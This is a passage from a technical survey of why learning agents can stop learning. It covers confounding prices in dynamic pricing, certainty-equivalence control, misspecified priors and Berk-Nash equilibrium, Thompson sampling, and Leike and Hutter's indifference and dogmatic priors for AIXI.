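The seller with a discount factor of 0.9 who gives up on £10 after two refusals knows she may be wrong. Her belief is then Beta(1, 3), which gives a one-in-eight probability that more than half of all customers would pay £10. She stops because she expects further testing to lose more discounted revenue than it would gain. If the true shares vary from shop to shop as her prior assumes, one in eight of the sellers who stop at this point have abandoned the better price, but no other policy would have given them more discounted revenue on average.

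It is hard to call that a failure of reasoning. Regret, however, counts every customer equally, whereas this seller gives all the customers after the fiftieth about half a percent of the total weight. Both a permanent loss and the cost of avoiding it therefore have little effect on her objective. Easley and Kiefer (1989), in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, prove that for any tolerance, however small, some policy comes within that tolerance of the optimum and still lets the agent learn everything the data could reveal. Other policies equally close to the optimum behave very differently in the long run. The seller could, for example, try £10 on a few customers in the distant future, and then again at ever longer intervals forever. The discounted cost would be negligible and she would eventually learn the truth. So a discounting agent saves almost nothing by giving up learning, and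 an outsider who cares about the distant future has good reason to want it to keep learning.

The defence of stopping also assumes that the prior describes the world fairly well. When it does not, planning ahead gives little protection, because the agent uses the same prior to calculate the value of information. If half the meals at the bistro are good, the diner with a prior of Beta(1, 21) for the noodle bar gives it about one chance in two million of being the better restaurant. Even if a single visit would tell her everything, the formula for the most that information could bring implies that she would go only if all future dinners together carried about 42 million times the weight of tonight's. Her calculation follows correctly from her prior, but the one-in-eight argument does not apply here, because nothing guarantees that restaurants she considers hopeless are hopeless as often as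 she thinks. Her policy can therefore be a poor one even by the standard of discounted reward.

### A price that teaches nothing

Rothschild's seller learns about demand at a price only by charging it. Real sellers can choose from a whole range of prices and usually assume that demand at one price is related to demand at another. Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that a seller can stay ignorant even under these conditions. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, analyse a greedy version of McLennan's problem in detail, motivated by firms that price consumer loans by repeatedly estimating demand and then charging whatever price looks best.

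Their seller chooses any price $p$ between 0.5 and 1.5, in arbitrary units, for each customer in turn. She knows that demand follows one of two lines:

$$\text{steep: } \Pr(\text{sale}) = 1.4-0.9p, \qquad \text{flat: } \Pr(\text{sale}) = 0.8-0.3p.$$

The best price is 0.78 if demand is steep and 1.33 if it is flat. The two demand lines cross at a price of 1, where half of the customers would buy in either case. Harrison and colleagues call such a price uninformative, because neither a sale nor a refusal helps the seller tell which line is correct.

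Let $q$ be the seller's probability that demand is flat. A greedy seller maximises the price times the average of the two demand lines, weighted by her beliefs, and so charges

$$p(q)=\frac{1.4-0.6q}{1.8-1.2q}.$$

With $q = 0.5$ the seller charges 0.92. With $q = 2/3$ she charges exactly 1 and learns nothing, so she charges the next customer 1 again. This is the confounding belief, at which the price that looks best is uninformative.

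A seller with some other prior might seem unlikely to land exactly on two thirds. She does not have to, because her beliefs can approach it without ever passing it. Let $x = q/(1-q)$ be her odds on flat demand, so that the confounding belief corresponds to odds of 2. Substituting her price into Bayes' rule shows how far her odds are from 2 after each customer:

$$2-x_{\text{new}} = (2-x)\cdot\frac{9+6x}{9+8x}\ \text{ after a refusal},\qquad 2-x_{\text{new}} = (2-x)\cdot\frac{21+4x}{21+2x}\ \text{ after a sale}.$$

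Both fractions are positive, so the distance never changes sign. If the odds start below 2, they stay below 2. A refusal moves the odds closer to 2, but it also moves the price closer to 1, so the next customer's decision carries less information. Harrison and colleagues prove the same result for every pair of linear demand curves that has a confounding belief.

Now suppose the seller starts at $q = 0.5$. Her beliefs must converge, and they cannot settle strictly between 0 and 2/3, because every price she charges in that range is informative. So they end at 0, where she is certain that demand is steep, or at 2/3. By her own lights her beliefs are a martingale, the fair game of the earlier proof about correct priors, so the average of the possible end points must equal her starting point:

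$$\tfrac12 = \tfrac23\cdot\Pr(\text{stuck}) + 0\cdot\Pr(\text{not stuck}),$$

which makes the probability of getting stuck 3/4. If demand is flat, she cannot become certain that it is steep, since Bayes' rule does not lead an agent to rule out a truth to which it gave positive weight. She then gets stuck with probability 1. The two hypotheses are equally likely and the overall probability is 3/4, so if demand is steep she gets stuck with probability 1/2.

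The seller's prior gives flat demand a probability of one half, so it is not wrong in any ordinary sense. But if demand is flat, she will never learn that it is. The same is true of every prior that gives flat demand a probability below two thirds. Even with a probability of 0.9, she has a 22% chance of never learning it.

### Simulated losses and two corrections

A seller who gets stuck loses a modest amount on every later customer. A price of 1 earns an average of 0.5, whereas the best price earns 0.533 if demand is flat and 0.544 if it is steep, so the seller loses 6.3% or 8.2% of the ideal profit. Weighted by the probabilities of getting stuck, these losses give a predicted long-run average of 5.2% per customer. Harrison and colleagues simulated 10,000 sequences of customers, half under each hypothesis. The loss equaled the ideal profit from 14.5 customers after 250 customers and from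 27.4 after 500, an increase of 5.2% of the ideal profit per additional customer.

They then tested two small corrections. The first forbids the seller to charge prices too close to 1. Her total loss then levels off, because she learns something from every price she may still charge. After 10,000 customers it was 39.6 when the forbidden zone extended 0.05 on either side of 1, and 6.9 when it extended 0.2. Under the second correction, the seller follows the greedy rule unless her belief comes too close to two thirds, in which case she charges a fixed test price. In the best version, she charged 0.5 whenever her belief was within 0.3 of two thirds, and had lost 4.1 after 2,000 customers. At the rate seen in the first simulations, an uncorrected seller would by then have lost about 105. The test price has to be informative. With a test price of 1, the loss was between 113 and 144, worse than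 with no correction.

For both corrections, the authors prove that the total loss stays below a constant no matter how many customers come. A little deliberate exploration is enough here because the seller knows exactly which prices would stop her from learning. With more than two hypotheses she may not know this, and the authors see no obvious way to extend the rule that forbids prices. They suggest that a general version of the other rule should experiment whenever learning slows down.

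Greedy pricing can also succeed without correction. In another of the paper's examples, both hypotheses use the logit curve, an S-shaped demand curve common in practice. The best prices under the two hypotheses are 0.80 and 3.13, so far apart that the seller's expected profit, averaged over the hypotheses, has two peaks. As her belief passes 0.54, her price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12. The uninformative price of 0.95 lies between those prices, so she never charges it. Her beliefs approach the truth exponentially fast, and the simulated loss levelled off at about 3.8. In the paper's experiments with other families of demand curves, however, cases like the linear one were typical.

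The linear trap also differs from a decoy, the false hypothesis in the previous section whose recommended action produces exactly the results it predicts. A seller who was sure that demand was steep would charge 0.78, and one who was sure that it was flat would charge 1.33. Both prices are informative, so either seller would discover if she was wrong. The agent that Slivkins and colleagues study acts on whichever hypothesis fits best, so it would escape the trap. The greedy Bayesian gets stuck because she charges a compromise price that neither hypothesis recommends, and this is the one price at which the two hypotheses cannot be told apart.

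### When patience is enough

A seller who looks ahead has a reason to leave the confounding belief. At $q = 2/3$, learning the true demand line would be worth about 0.037 per customer from then on. Charging 0.5 as a test costs 0.125 per customer in expected revenue, but it is highly informative because 95% of customers buy at that price if demand is steep and 65% if it is flat. Twenty tests would usually be enough to identify the true line, and the seller would earn back their total cost of 2.5 over about 70 customers.

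Whether she runs such tests depends on her discount factor. McLennan showed that for suitable demand lines and a small enough positive discount factor, the optimal policy stays close enough to the greedy one that beliefs still cannot cross the confounding belief. Learning is then incomplete with positive probability. Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, add that almost uninformative actions are generally not optimal when the discount factor is close to one. The optimal price must then jump across the uninformative price, as the greedy price does in the logit example.

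So enough patience can prevent incomplete learning in McLennan's problem, but no amount can in Rothschild's. Rothschild's seller can become so pessimistic about the price she has stopped charging that the value of trying it again is arbitrarily small, so for any degree of patience, some run of bad luck makes her stop. McLennan's seller gets stuck only at one particular belief, where she is still very uncertain and information has a fixed positive value. If she cares enough about the future, that value exceeds the cost of a test. When she is nearly certain of one hypothesis, she charges close to the best price under that hypothesis. That price is informative, so she keeps learning at no extra cost.

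Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, prove that a discounting agent's beliefs converge under general conditions, though not always to the truth. Whether complete learning is optimal depends on the problem. In 1991, Philippe Aghion, Patrick Bolton and colleagues studied agents with fairly general sets of actions. They found that whether an optimal agent eventually attains the highest possible payoff depends heavily on local properties of the payoff function, such as its smoothness. Loertscher and McLennan give a simple criterion for problems with finitely many hypotheses and a policy that varies continuously with beliefs. Beliefs converge either to certainty or to a belief at which the agent chooses an uninformative action, so learning is complete if no belief of the second kind exists.

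They also show that learning can be incomplete even without a barrier that beliefs cannot cross, because a confounding belief can attract nearby beliefs through what they call a stochastic ratchet effect. In the linear example, when the seller's odds are close to 2, a refusal reduces their distance from 2 to 84% of its previous value, and a sale increases it to 116%. Sales and refusals are about equally likely there, and one of each reduces the distance to $0.84 \times 1.16$, or 97%, of its earlier value, so over many customers it shrinks towards zero. More generally, if the logarithm of the distance falls on average near the confounding belief, beliefs that start close enough converge to it with high probability. If it rises on average, they never converge to it. Loertscher and McLennan use this approach to construct traps for any finite number of hypotheses, and the traps persist when the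 discount factor is positive but small.

How common such traps are depends on how much the agent observes. When a customer can only buy or refuse, a price is uninformative if the probability of a sale is the same under both hypotheses, which happens wherever the two demand curves cross. If customers could buy none, one or two units, two probabilities would have to match at the same price, which would usually take a coincidence. Loertscher and McLennan point out an important exception. If a law has fixed the price for years, the seller has already ruled out every hypothesis that fails to predict demand at that price. The remaining hypotheses all predict the same demand there, so the price is uninformative by the time the seller is free to change it.

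### Acting on the best estimate

Many practical systems keep only a best estimate of an unknown quantity, rather than a full probability distribution over hypotheses. They act as if the estimate were exact, then update it with the result. Engineers call this certainty-equivalence control. In *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, Keskin and Zeevi (2017) show that it can also settle on inferior actions, even when the unknown quantity can be any real number.

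In their main example, an agent chooses a number $x_t$ in each round and observes $y_t = \theta x_t + \varepsilon_t$, where $\theta$ is an unknown sensitivity and $\varepsilon_t$ is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3. If the agent knew $\theta$, it would choose $\theta - 1$. Instead it chooses $\hat\theta_t - 1$, where $\hat\theta_t$ is its least-squares estimate from the earlier rounds. After $t$ rounds the new estimate is

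$$\hat\theta_{t+1} = \theta + \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{t} x_s\varepsilon_s}{\sum_{s=1}^{t} x_s^2}.$$

The denominator measures how much information the agent has collected. If its estimate is 1, the agent chooses 0, observes only noise, adds nothing to the denominator, and keeps the same estimate. If its estimate is close to 1, it chooses a number close to 0 and learns very slowly. Keskin and Zeevi prove that either the denominator grows without limit and the estimate converges to the truth, or the denominator stays finite and the estimate converges to 1. The second outcome has positive probability whatever the true sensitivity is. In 2,000 simulated runs with a true sensitivity of 2.5 and a first choice of 1, the estimate was stuck near 1 in 20% of runs after both 10,000 and 30,000 rounds.

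A doctor adjusting the dose of a drug might face this problem. She knows from long practice how patients respond to the standard dose and wants to learn how sensitive they are to changes in it. If her estimate leads her back to the standard dose, she can no longer learn about that sensitivity from her patients' results.

The agent's estimate can get stuck even when the true sensitivity changes over time. In another simulation, the true sensitivity moved slowly up and down between 2.5 and 4.5, and the estimate still got stuck at 1 in 20% of the runs. While the agent chooses numbers near 0, its observations barely reflect the sensitivity, so it hardly notices the change. It escapes only if the sensitivity keeps moving away from 1 faster than a certain critical rate.

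Keskin and Zeevi's own remedy is to base each of the agent's estimates on a limited window of recent rounds, with a length that adapts over time. If all the choices in the window are close to 0, the denominator is small and the noise pushes the estimate far from 1, so the agent makes an informative choice without deciding to explore. With the full record, older observations would have kept the estimate in place. Keskin and Zeevi prove that this method avoids incomplete learning in a broad class of problems, including some in which the truth changes slowly.

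The agent can also avoid incomplete learning by ruling out the troublesome estimate in advance. If it knows that the sensitivity is at least 1.5, it never chooses a number below 0.5, its information keeps growing, and its estimate converges to the truth with probability 1. This holds only if the range it allows contains the true value.

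## Theorems on agents whose prior excludes the truth

An agent's prior is misspecified if the range of values it allows excludes the true one, and no amount of evidence can then lead the agent to the truth. Its beliefs are a martingale, meaning that the expected next belief equals the current one, only under its own probabilities. Since those probabilities are wrong, its beliefs may in fact drift steadily in one direction or never settle.

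### Berk's theorem

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk worked out where beliefs go when an observer with a misspecified prior simply watches data arrive. They concentrate on the models closest to the truth, where the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures closeness. If $Q(y)$ is the true probability of outcome $y$ and $Q_\theta(y)$ is its probability under model $\theta$, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_\theta)=\sum_y Q(y)\,\ln\frac{Q(y)}{Q_\theta(y)}.$$

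It is the average amount per observation by which a forecaster using model $\theta$ scores worse than one who knows the truth, with natural logarithms in place of base 2. It is zero only if the model is exactly right. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) gives a version of Berk's theorem in which the weight on any set of models that fit worse than the best by some fixed margin shrinks exponentially.

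Suppose someone reads reports of every meal at the noodle bar, where 70% are good, but considers only two possibilities, 50% and 90%. Both are 20 percentage points from the truth, but their divergences from it are 0.082 and 0.154. A bad meal is five times as probable under the 50% model as under the 90% model, while a good meal is only 1.8 times as probable under the 90% model. On balance, each report shifts the odds about 7% towards the 50% model, and after 100 reports they typically exceed a thousand to one. The reader becomes almost certain of the 50% model, although it is false, and further reports tend to increase that certainty.

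Beliefs may not converge when two models are equally close to the truth. If half the meals are good and the reader considers only rates of 25% and 75%, each good meal triples the odds on 75% and each bad one divides them by three. The reader keeps swinging between near certainty of 25% and near certainty of 75% forever.

When models have continuous parameters, several explanations often fit the data equally well. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, shows that Bayes' rule then favours those that need fewer exact coincidences, because more of the nearby parameter values fit almost as well. In Jin's example, two explanations perfectly fit a worker's stalled career. Either she has no ability, or she has some and bad circumstances exactly cancel it. The first needs one coincidence and the second needs two, so she comes to blame herself.

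### When the closest model depends on the price

An agent that chooses its own data also influences which model is closest to the truth. Suppose a shop can charge £5 or £10, and daily sales vary around an average with a standard deviation of 10. The owner considers two models, both of which are wrong.

| | Sales at £5 | Sales at £10 | Revenue at £5 | Revenue at £10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-sensitive customers | 60 | 20 | £300 | £200 |
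| Loyal customers | 50 | 30 | £250 | £300 |
| Truth | 53 | 21 | £265 | £210 |

For normal distributions with the same standard deviation $s$, the KL divergence is the squared difference between the averages, divided by $2s^2$. At £5 it is 0.245 for the price-sensitive model and 0.045 for the loyal one. At £10 it is 0.005 and 0.405 respectively. So if the owner charges £5, the loyal model fits the data better, and under that model she should charge £10. If she charges £10, the price-sensitive model fits better, and under that model she should charge £5.

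Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define a steady state for such problems. Let $\sigma(a)$ be the share of the time that the agent takes action $a$. The agent's models then compete on the weighted divergence

$$K(\sigma,\theta)=\sum_a \sigma(a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)\big).$$

A set of shares $\sigma$ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if, under some belief, every action the agent uses maximises its expected immediate reward, and that belief gives weight only to models that minimise $K(\sigma,\theta)$. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, the second condition would be that beliefs are correct. Esponda and Pouzo prove that an equilibrium always exists with finitely many actions and outcomes, and that if behaviour converges, it converges to an equilibrium.

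The shop has no equilibrium with a single price, since each price undermines the belief that would justify it. Let $x$ be the share of days at £10. The owner can keep both models in play only if they fit equally well:

$$0.245(1-x)+0.005x = 0.045(1-x)+0.405x,$$

which gives $x = 1/3$. She must also be indifferent between the prices. If $q$ is her probability that customers are loyal, this means $5(60-10q)=10(20+10q)$, so $q=2/3$.

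A greedy owner never randomises. She charges £5 while $q$ is below two thirds, which raises her log odds on loyalty by an average of 0.2 a day. Once $q$ is above two thirds she charges £10, which lowers them by an average of 0.4 a day. She therefore spends twice as many days at £5 as at £10, and loses £55 on each day at £10, or about £18 a day overall. Anyone without her preconceptions could see from her sales records that £5 brings in more, but both of her models rule out the averages she sees.

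### Endless cycling

Yaw Nyarko proved in 1991 that a greedy seller with a misspecified linear demand model and two prices can alternate between them forever. With a correct model, she would settle on the best price. In Esponda and Pouzo's version, the prices are 2 and 10, and average sales are 34 and 2. The only straight line through both points has an intercept of 42 and a slope of −4. The seller considers only intercepts from 33 to 40 and slopes from −3 to −3.5, which rules out this line. In the only equilibrium, she charges 10 one time in 36.

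Patience can hurt an agent whose prior excludes the truth, although it helped a seller at a confounding belief. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017) show this in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, which studies a Bayes-optimal agent in continuous time with two models, both false, and known noise. In their example, a seller can charge a low, middle or high price. Under one model, the profits are −3, 0 and 1 respectively, and under the other they are 1, 0 and −3. The true profits are −1.3, −0.3 and −1.3. As in the shop, the low and high prices each produce evidence against the model under which they are best. The middle price is uninformative.

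If the seller's discount rate exceeds $6/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the volatility of profits, she eventually charges the middle price forever. If it is lower, she switches between the outer prices forever. At even odds, testing an outer price costs her an expected 1 in current profit, but she believes that knowing the right model would earn her 1 from then on. For an agent with a correct model, this value of information falls to zero as beliefs settle. This seller's beliefs never settle, so she keeps giving up profit to test the outer prices. The middle price is in fact the best of the three, so the patient seller earns 1 less per unit of time than the impatient one.

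Bayes' rule never forces the agent to reject her wrong models, because every sequence of profits is possible under them. The paper adds that its results could describe what happens before she runs some non-Bayesian test of her assumptions. It also proves that beliefs converge at every discount rate if one model is at least as close to the truth as the other for every action.

### Overconfidence

Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack showed in 2018 that learning can also lead an agent steadily away from a good decision. Their agent is certain that her ability is higher than it is, and she learns about something else, such as the return to effort. In the special case that Esponda and Pouzo describe, average output is $(\alpha+a)\theta$, where $\alpha$ is ability, $a$ is effort and $\theta$ is the return to effort.

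Let true ability and the true return both be 1, and let effort cost $a^2/2$, so that the best effort equals the return. The agent believes her ability is 2. If she starts with the right effort of 1, she produces 2 where she expected 3, and concludes that the return is only 2/3. She cuts her effort to 2/3, produces 1.67, and now estimates the return at 0.625. Her effort and estimate both converge to 0.618. Her average output there is 1.618, which is what she predicts, so her results don't contradict her beliefs. Her net payoff has fallen from 1.5 to 1.43, so she would have done better not to learn from her results.

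Heidhues and his co-authors prove convergence even for agents who look ahead, under conditions on payoffs that leave only one equilibrium. In this example, letting ability vary in the model would fix the problem, because output at two effort levels would then reveal both unknowns.

### Which outcomes can last

In *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) ask which actions an agent can end up repeating forever. They allow any discount factor and almost any prior, but only finitely many actions and outcomes. They also assume that the outcomes possible under each of the agent's models are the same as those that are actually possible.

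Their first theorem is that a lasting action must be a uniform Berk-Nash equilibrium. If several closest models predict different results for the action, then for each of them the action must be a best choice under that model, or under a belief over models that predict the same results for the action as it does. Suppose a seller's customers have valuations spread evenly between £3 and £7. She thinks the range is either £0 to £8 or £2 to £10, and can charge any whole number of pounds from 3 to 7. At £5 half the customers buy, whereas her models predict 3/8 and 5/8, which are equally close. A price of £5 is best only under the second model. Her odds between the models wander like those of the reader with tied models, so she eventually becomes confident in the first and cuts her price. She therefore never settles on £5, even though it is the only Berk-Nash equilibrium.

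The second theorem concerns actions that are strictly best under every belief over the closest models. These are exactly the actions to which play converges with probability close to one whenever the agent's initial beliefs are close enough to those models. There may be several such actions, some of them bad. In one example, success has probability 1/12 with no effort, 1/2 with moderate effort and 9/10 with high effort, and high effort is best. The agent thinks the probabilities are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, all shifted by an unknown skill between −1/4 and 1/4. If she makes no effort, her success rate of 1/12 exactly matches the lowest skill, at which effort is not worthwhile. Under any prior that covers all the skill levels, she has a positive probability of settling on high effort and a positive probability of settling on no effort.

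A corollary covers agents who believe that their options are unrelated. Suppose a diner knows that 40% of the bistro's meals are good. Half of the noodle bar's meals are good, but she thinks the share is either 25% or 75%. Each meal there multiplies or divides her odds for the 75% share by three, with equal probability, so bad meals are certain to outnumber good ones by any given number at some point. With a discount factor of 0.99, five more bad meals than good ones are always enough to make her stop going. She abandons the better restaurant with probability one, however patient she is. For an agent with a correct model, the probability of this mistake approaches zero as patience increases.

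### Where exploration helps

Whether more exploration would help the shop owner depends on the true sales. The table keeps her two models and varies the truth.

| True sales at £5 and £10 | Better price | Closer model at £5 | Closer model at £10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 and 29 | £10 | Price-sensitive | Loyal | Settles on either price |
| 53 and 21 | £5 | Loyal | Price-sensitive | Never settles |
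| 54 and 26 | £5 | Loyal | Loyal | Settles on £10 |

Exploration works in the first case. If she starts with even odds and charges each price for 100 days, there is about a 98% chance that the results will lead her to choose £10, and later sales at £10 tend to confirm the choice. Occasional tests may not be enough to change the mind of an owner who has already settled on £5. If she tries £10 one day in ten, the nine days at £5 together favour the price-sensitive model by more than the day at £10 counts against it.

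In the second case she already explores forever. Suppose she also sets the price by a coin toss on some share of days. If that share is below two thirds, she still charges £10 on a third of all days. If it is higher, she settles on the right model for her purposes, but she charges £10 on more than a third of days because of the coin tosses alone. She would gain only if she tested both prices equally for a while and then stopped updating her beliefs. In the third case the loyal model is closer whatever she does, so no testing schedule can save her the £10 a day she loses. A prior that treated average sales at each price as a separate unknown would solve the problem in all three cases, given enough data on both prices.

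In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) prove that Thompson sampling, which acts on a model drawn at random from the posterior, leads to the same three patterns. When each model gains support from its own best action, the algorithm settles on one of them, and which one depends on early luck. When each loses support, beliefs fluctuate forever, with a stable long-run distribution. In the shop's second case the evidence must again balance, so Thompson sampling also charges £10 on a third of days and loses as much as greedy choice. Dai, Chen and Qian expect fluctuation among all of an agent's models to become rarer as the number of models grows, with beliefs more often concentrating on one or a few.

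### Thompson sampling when the truth has little weight

If the prior gives the truth even a small positive weight, Thompson sampling will eventually act on it. Suppose the diner thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the noodles are good, and that otherwise they are bad. Her bistro dinners never change these odds, so with Thompson sampling she waits 1,000 Fridays on average, or about 19 years, before first visiting the noodle bar, while a greedy diner would never go.

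*On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (2015) analyses this case of two actions and two models, one of them true. The proofs use the fact that the reciprocal of the true model's posterior probability is a martingale. So if the true model starts with probability $p$, the chance that its probability ever falls as low as $B$ is at most $B/p$. For the diner, who starts the true model at one in a thousand, the chance that its probability ever drops to one in a million is at most one in a thousand.

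This protects her only if she has enough time. In an example from *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024), safe arms succeed half the time, and the prior gives each risky arm a probability of only $1/T^2$ of succeeding three quarters of the time, where $T$ is the number of rounds. The algorithm has a chance of order $1/T$ of ever trying a risky arm. If the risky arms are good and it never tries them, it loses about a quarter of a success in every round. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) points out that standard guarantees for a fixed truth avoid this problem by assuming a diffuse prior. Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, prove that for every prior, average regret with $K$ arms is at most $14\sqrt{TK}$. But the average is over truths drawn from that prior, so a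 truth with very little weight hardly affects it.

### Proposed responses

**Concern for misspecification.** An agent can hedge against the possibility that all its models are wrong. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) gives a criterion that judges an action by its worst case over all distributions, with a penalty of $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the agent's models. A lower $\lambda$ means more concern. For the shop, this subtracts $50p^2/\lambda$ from expected revenue at price $p$ under each model. With $\lambda=50$, the owner charges £5 even if she is certain that customers are loyal. That price is right in the second and third cases but costs her £10 a day in the first. In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, Lanzani (2025) lets the concern depend on experience, so that it fades while some model explains the data well. These changes in concern can themselves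 produce cycles in behaviour.

**Infra-Bayesianism.** Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed replacing each hypothesis with a set of probability distributions, so that a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. The agent judges a policy by its lowest expected reward over the set. The shop owner might suppose only that average sales lie between 50 and 60 at £5 and between 20 and 30 at £10. All three truths fit this hypothesis, and she charges £5 because that guarantees an average of at least £250 a day. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) seeks algorithms with regret bounds for every such hypothesis in a class, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies this worst-case planning to reinforcement learning. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) explains that the guarantee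 is weaker than the usual one because it measures regret only against the worst-case value of the true hypothesis. An owner who charges £5 when £10 would earn more has no regret by this standard, as long as she averages at least £250 a day.

**Selection by results.** *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) studies which models persist when agents with different models compete and those with higher actual payoffs survive. The surviving models need not be accurate. In the shop's second case, for example, an owner certain of the price-sensitive model would charge £5 every day and earn more than one who gave both models some probability.

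## Theorems on universal priors that keep AIXI from learning

The agents in the last section failed because their priors left out the truth. A universal prior like AIXI's includes everything a computer could simulate, but Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that such a prior can still keep AIXI from ever trying a better action. This can happen without bad luck, even if the agent is patient.

### How AIXI works

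In each round AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which is an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It assumes that some computer program turns its actions into percepts, but does not know which one, so it considers all of them. A program of $\ell$ bits starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$. AIXI discards a program as soon as the program's output contradicts what it has seen. It then takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward, averaged over the remaining programs by weight.

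The programs need something to run on. A universal Turing machine $U$ is an idealised computer that can imitate any other computer, provided that the program begins with a suitable interpreter. The choice of $U$ is like the choice of a programming language, in that it decides which environments have short programs. The universal mixture

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:t})\text{ begins with }e_{1:t}} 2^{-|p|}$$

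is the total weight of the programs $p$ that print the percepts $e_1,\dots,e_t$ when they receive the actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$. It is also, in effect, an average over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. Write $V_\xi^\pi(h)$ for the discounted future reward that the mixture predicts for policy $\pi$ after history $h$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the policy that maximises this value. No real computer can run it.

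Some programs output a few percepts and then stop producing output, so the mixture's probabilities can add up to less than one. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes two interpretations of the missing probability: the agent's chance of dying, or ignorance about what comes next. The theorems below hold under either interpretation.

### Changing the machine

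Suppose two forecasters use universal priors built on different machines, $U$ and $V$. To run $V$'s programs, $U$ needs an interpreter, say 100 bits long, in front of each one. $U$ therefore gives any run of data at least $2^{-100}$ times the probability that $V$ gives it. On the logarithmic score from the first section, the forecaster with $U$ does at most 100 bits worse in total over an endless sequence. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, warns that this constant bound can be made as large as one likes by choosing the machine after seeing the sequence.

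For this reason, researchers have generally treated the choice of machine as unimportant. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), they prove only theorems that are true for every universal machine. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) similarly described AIXI as "completely and essentially uniquely defined".

A constant factor matters much more to an agent. As with the diner's bistro dinners, no percept changes the odds between hypotheses that agree about everything the agent does, so a hundredfold head start from the choice of machine can last forever. Hutter's convergence theorem for AIXI covers only the policy that AIXI follows. If $\mu$ is the true environment, $\pi$ is AIXI's own policy and $h_t$ is the history after $t$ rounds, then with probability 1

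$$V_\xi^{\pi}(h_t)-V_\mu^{\pi}(h_t)\to 0 .$$

This is on-policy value convergence, and it does not extend to the policies that AIXI avoids.

### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter's first bad prior makes all actions look equally good. It requires an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ rounds, which cares about no reward after round $m$. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. A new machine $U'$ reads the first $m$ bits of every program as a key $s$, and hands the rest of the program, $p$, to the ordinary machine $U$. In each round it flips the agent's action if the corresponding bit of the key is 1:

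$$U'(s_{1:m}\,p,\;a_{1:m}) = U(p,\;a_{1:m}\oplus s_{1:m}),$$

where $\oplus$ stands for this flipping. All keys have the same length and so the same weight. Whichever action the agent takes, the program behind the key is equally likely to receive a 0 or a 1. A one-time pad hides a message in the same way.

Experience does not help the agent, because each new bit of the key is as uncertain as the first. Even if the agent works out that the environment rewards a 1, it cannot tell which action will arrive as a 1. Every policy has the same expected reward, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

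Each lifetime needs its own machine, because if the agent's lifetime is longer than the key, its later actions reach the environment unscrambled and its choices matter again. The machine is also unusual in having no programs of $m$ bits or fewer. For a lifetime of 1,000 rounds, it makes every ordinary program 1,000 bits longer. Leike and Hutter point out that a forecaster has a similar problem with such a machine, since a guarantee of at most $m$ errors is useless when it makes only $m$ predictions. The indifference prior therefore does little to distinguish agents from forecasters.

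### The dogmatic prior

The second bad prior does separate them, and it also works for an agent with an infinite lifetime. For any computable policy $\pi$, however poor, Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior under which AIXI keeps following $\pi$. They call this prior dogmatic because the agent conforms to $\pi$ in the expectation that deviating would lead to hell.

The construction adds one environment, $\nu$, to an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$. As long as the agent does what $\pi$ prescribes, $\nu$ produces percepts with exactly the probabilities that $\xi$ gives them. After the first deviation, it pays zero forever. Since $\pi$ is computable, $\nu$ belongs to the class of environments that AIXI considers. The new mixture is

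$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. (The weights of a universal prior need not add up to one.) The new prior is still universal, because $\xi$ gave every environment some weight and multiplying by $\varepsilon/2$ leaves that weight positive.

Now suppose that the agent has complied so far. Its history $h$ then has the same probability under $\nu$ as under $\xi$, and by Bayes' rule the posterior weight of $\nu$ is

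$$\frac{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)}{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

The history cancels out, so this weight is the same after a million rounds as before the first. The agent still learns as usual about everything that happens while it complies.

Its next decision is a comparison of two values. If it keeps complying, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same rewards, so it expects $V_\xi^\pi(h)$. If it deviates, $\nu$ pays nothing and the rest of the mixture pays at most 1, so it expects at most

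$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}<\varepsilon .$$

The agent therefore complies for as long as $V_\xi^\pi(h)$ is greater than $\varepsilon$.

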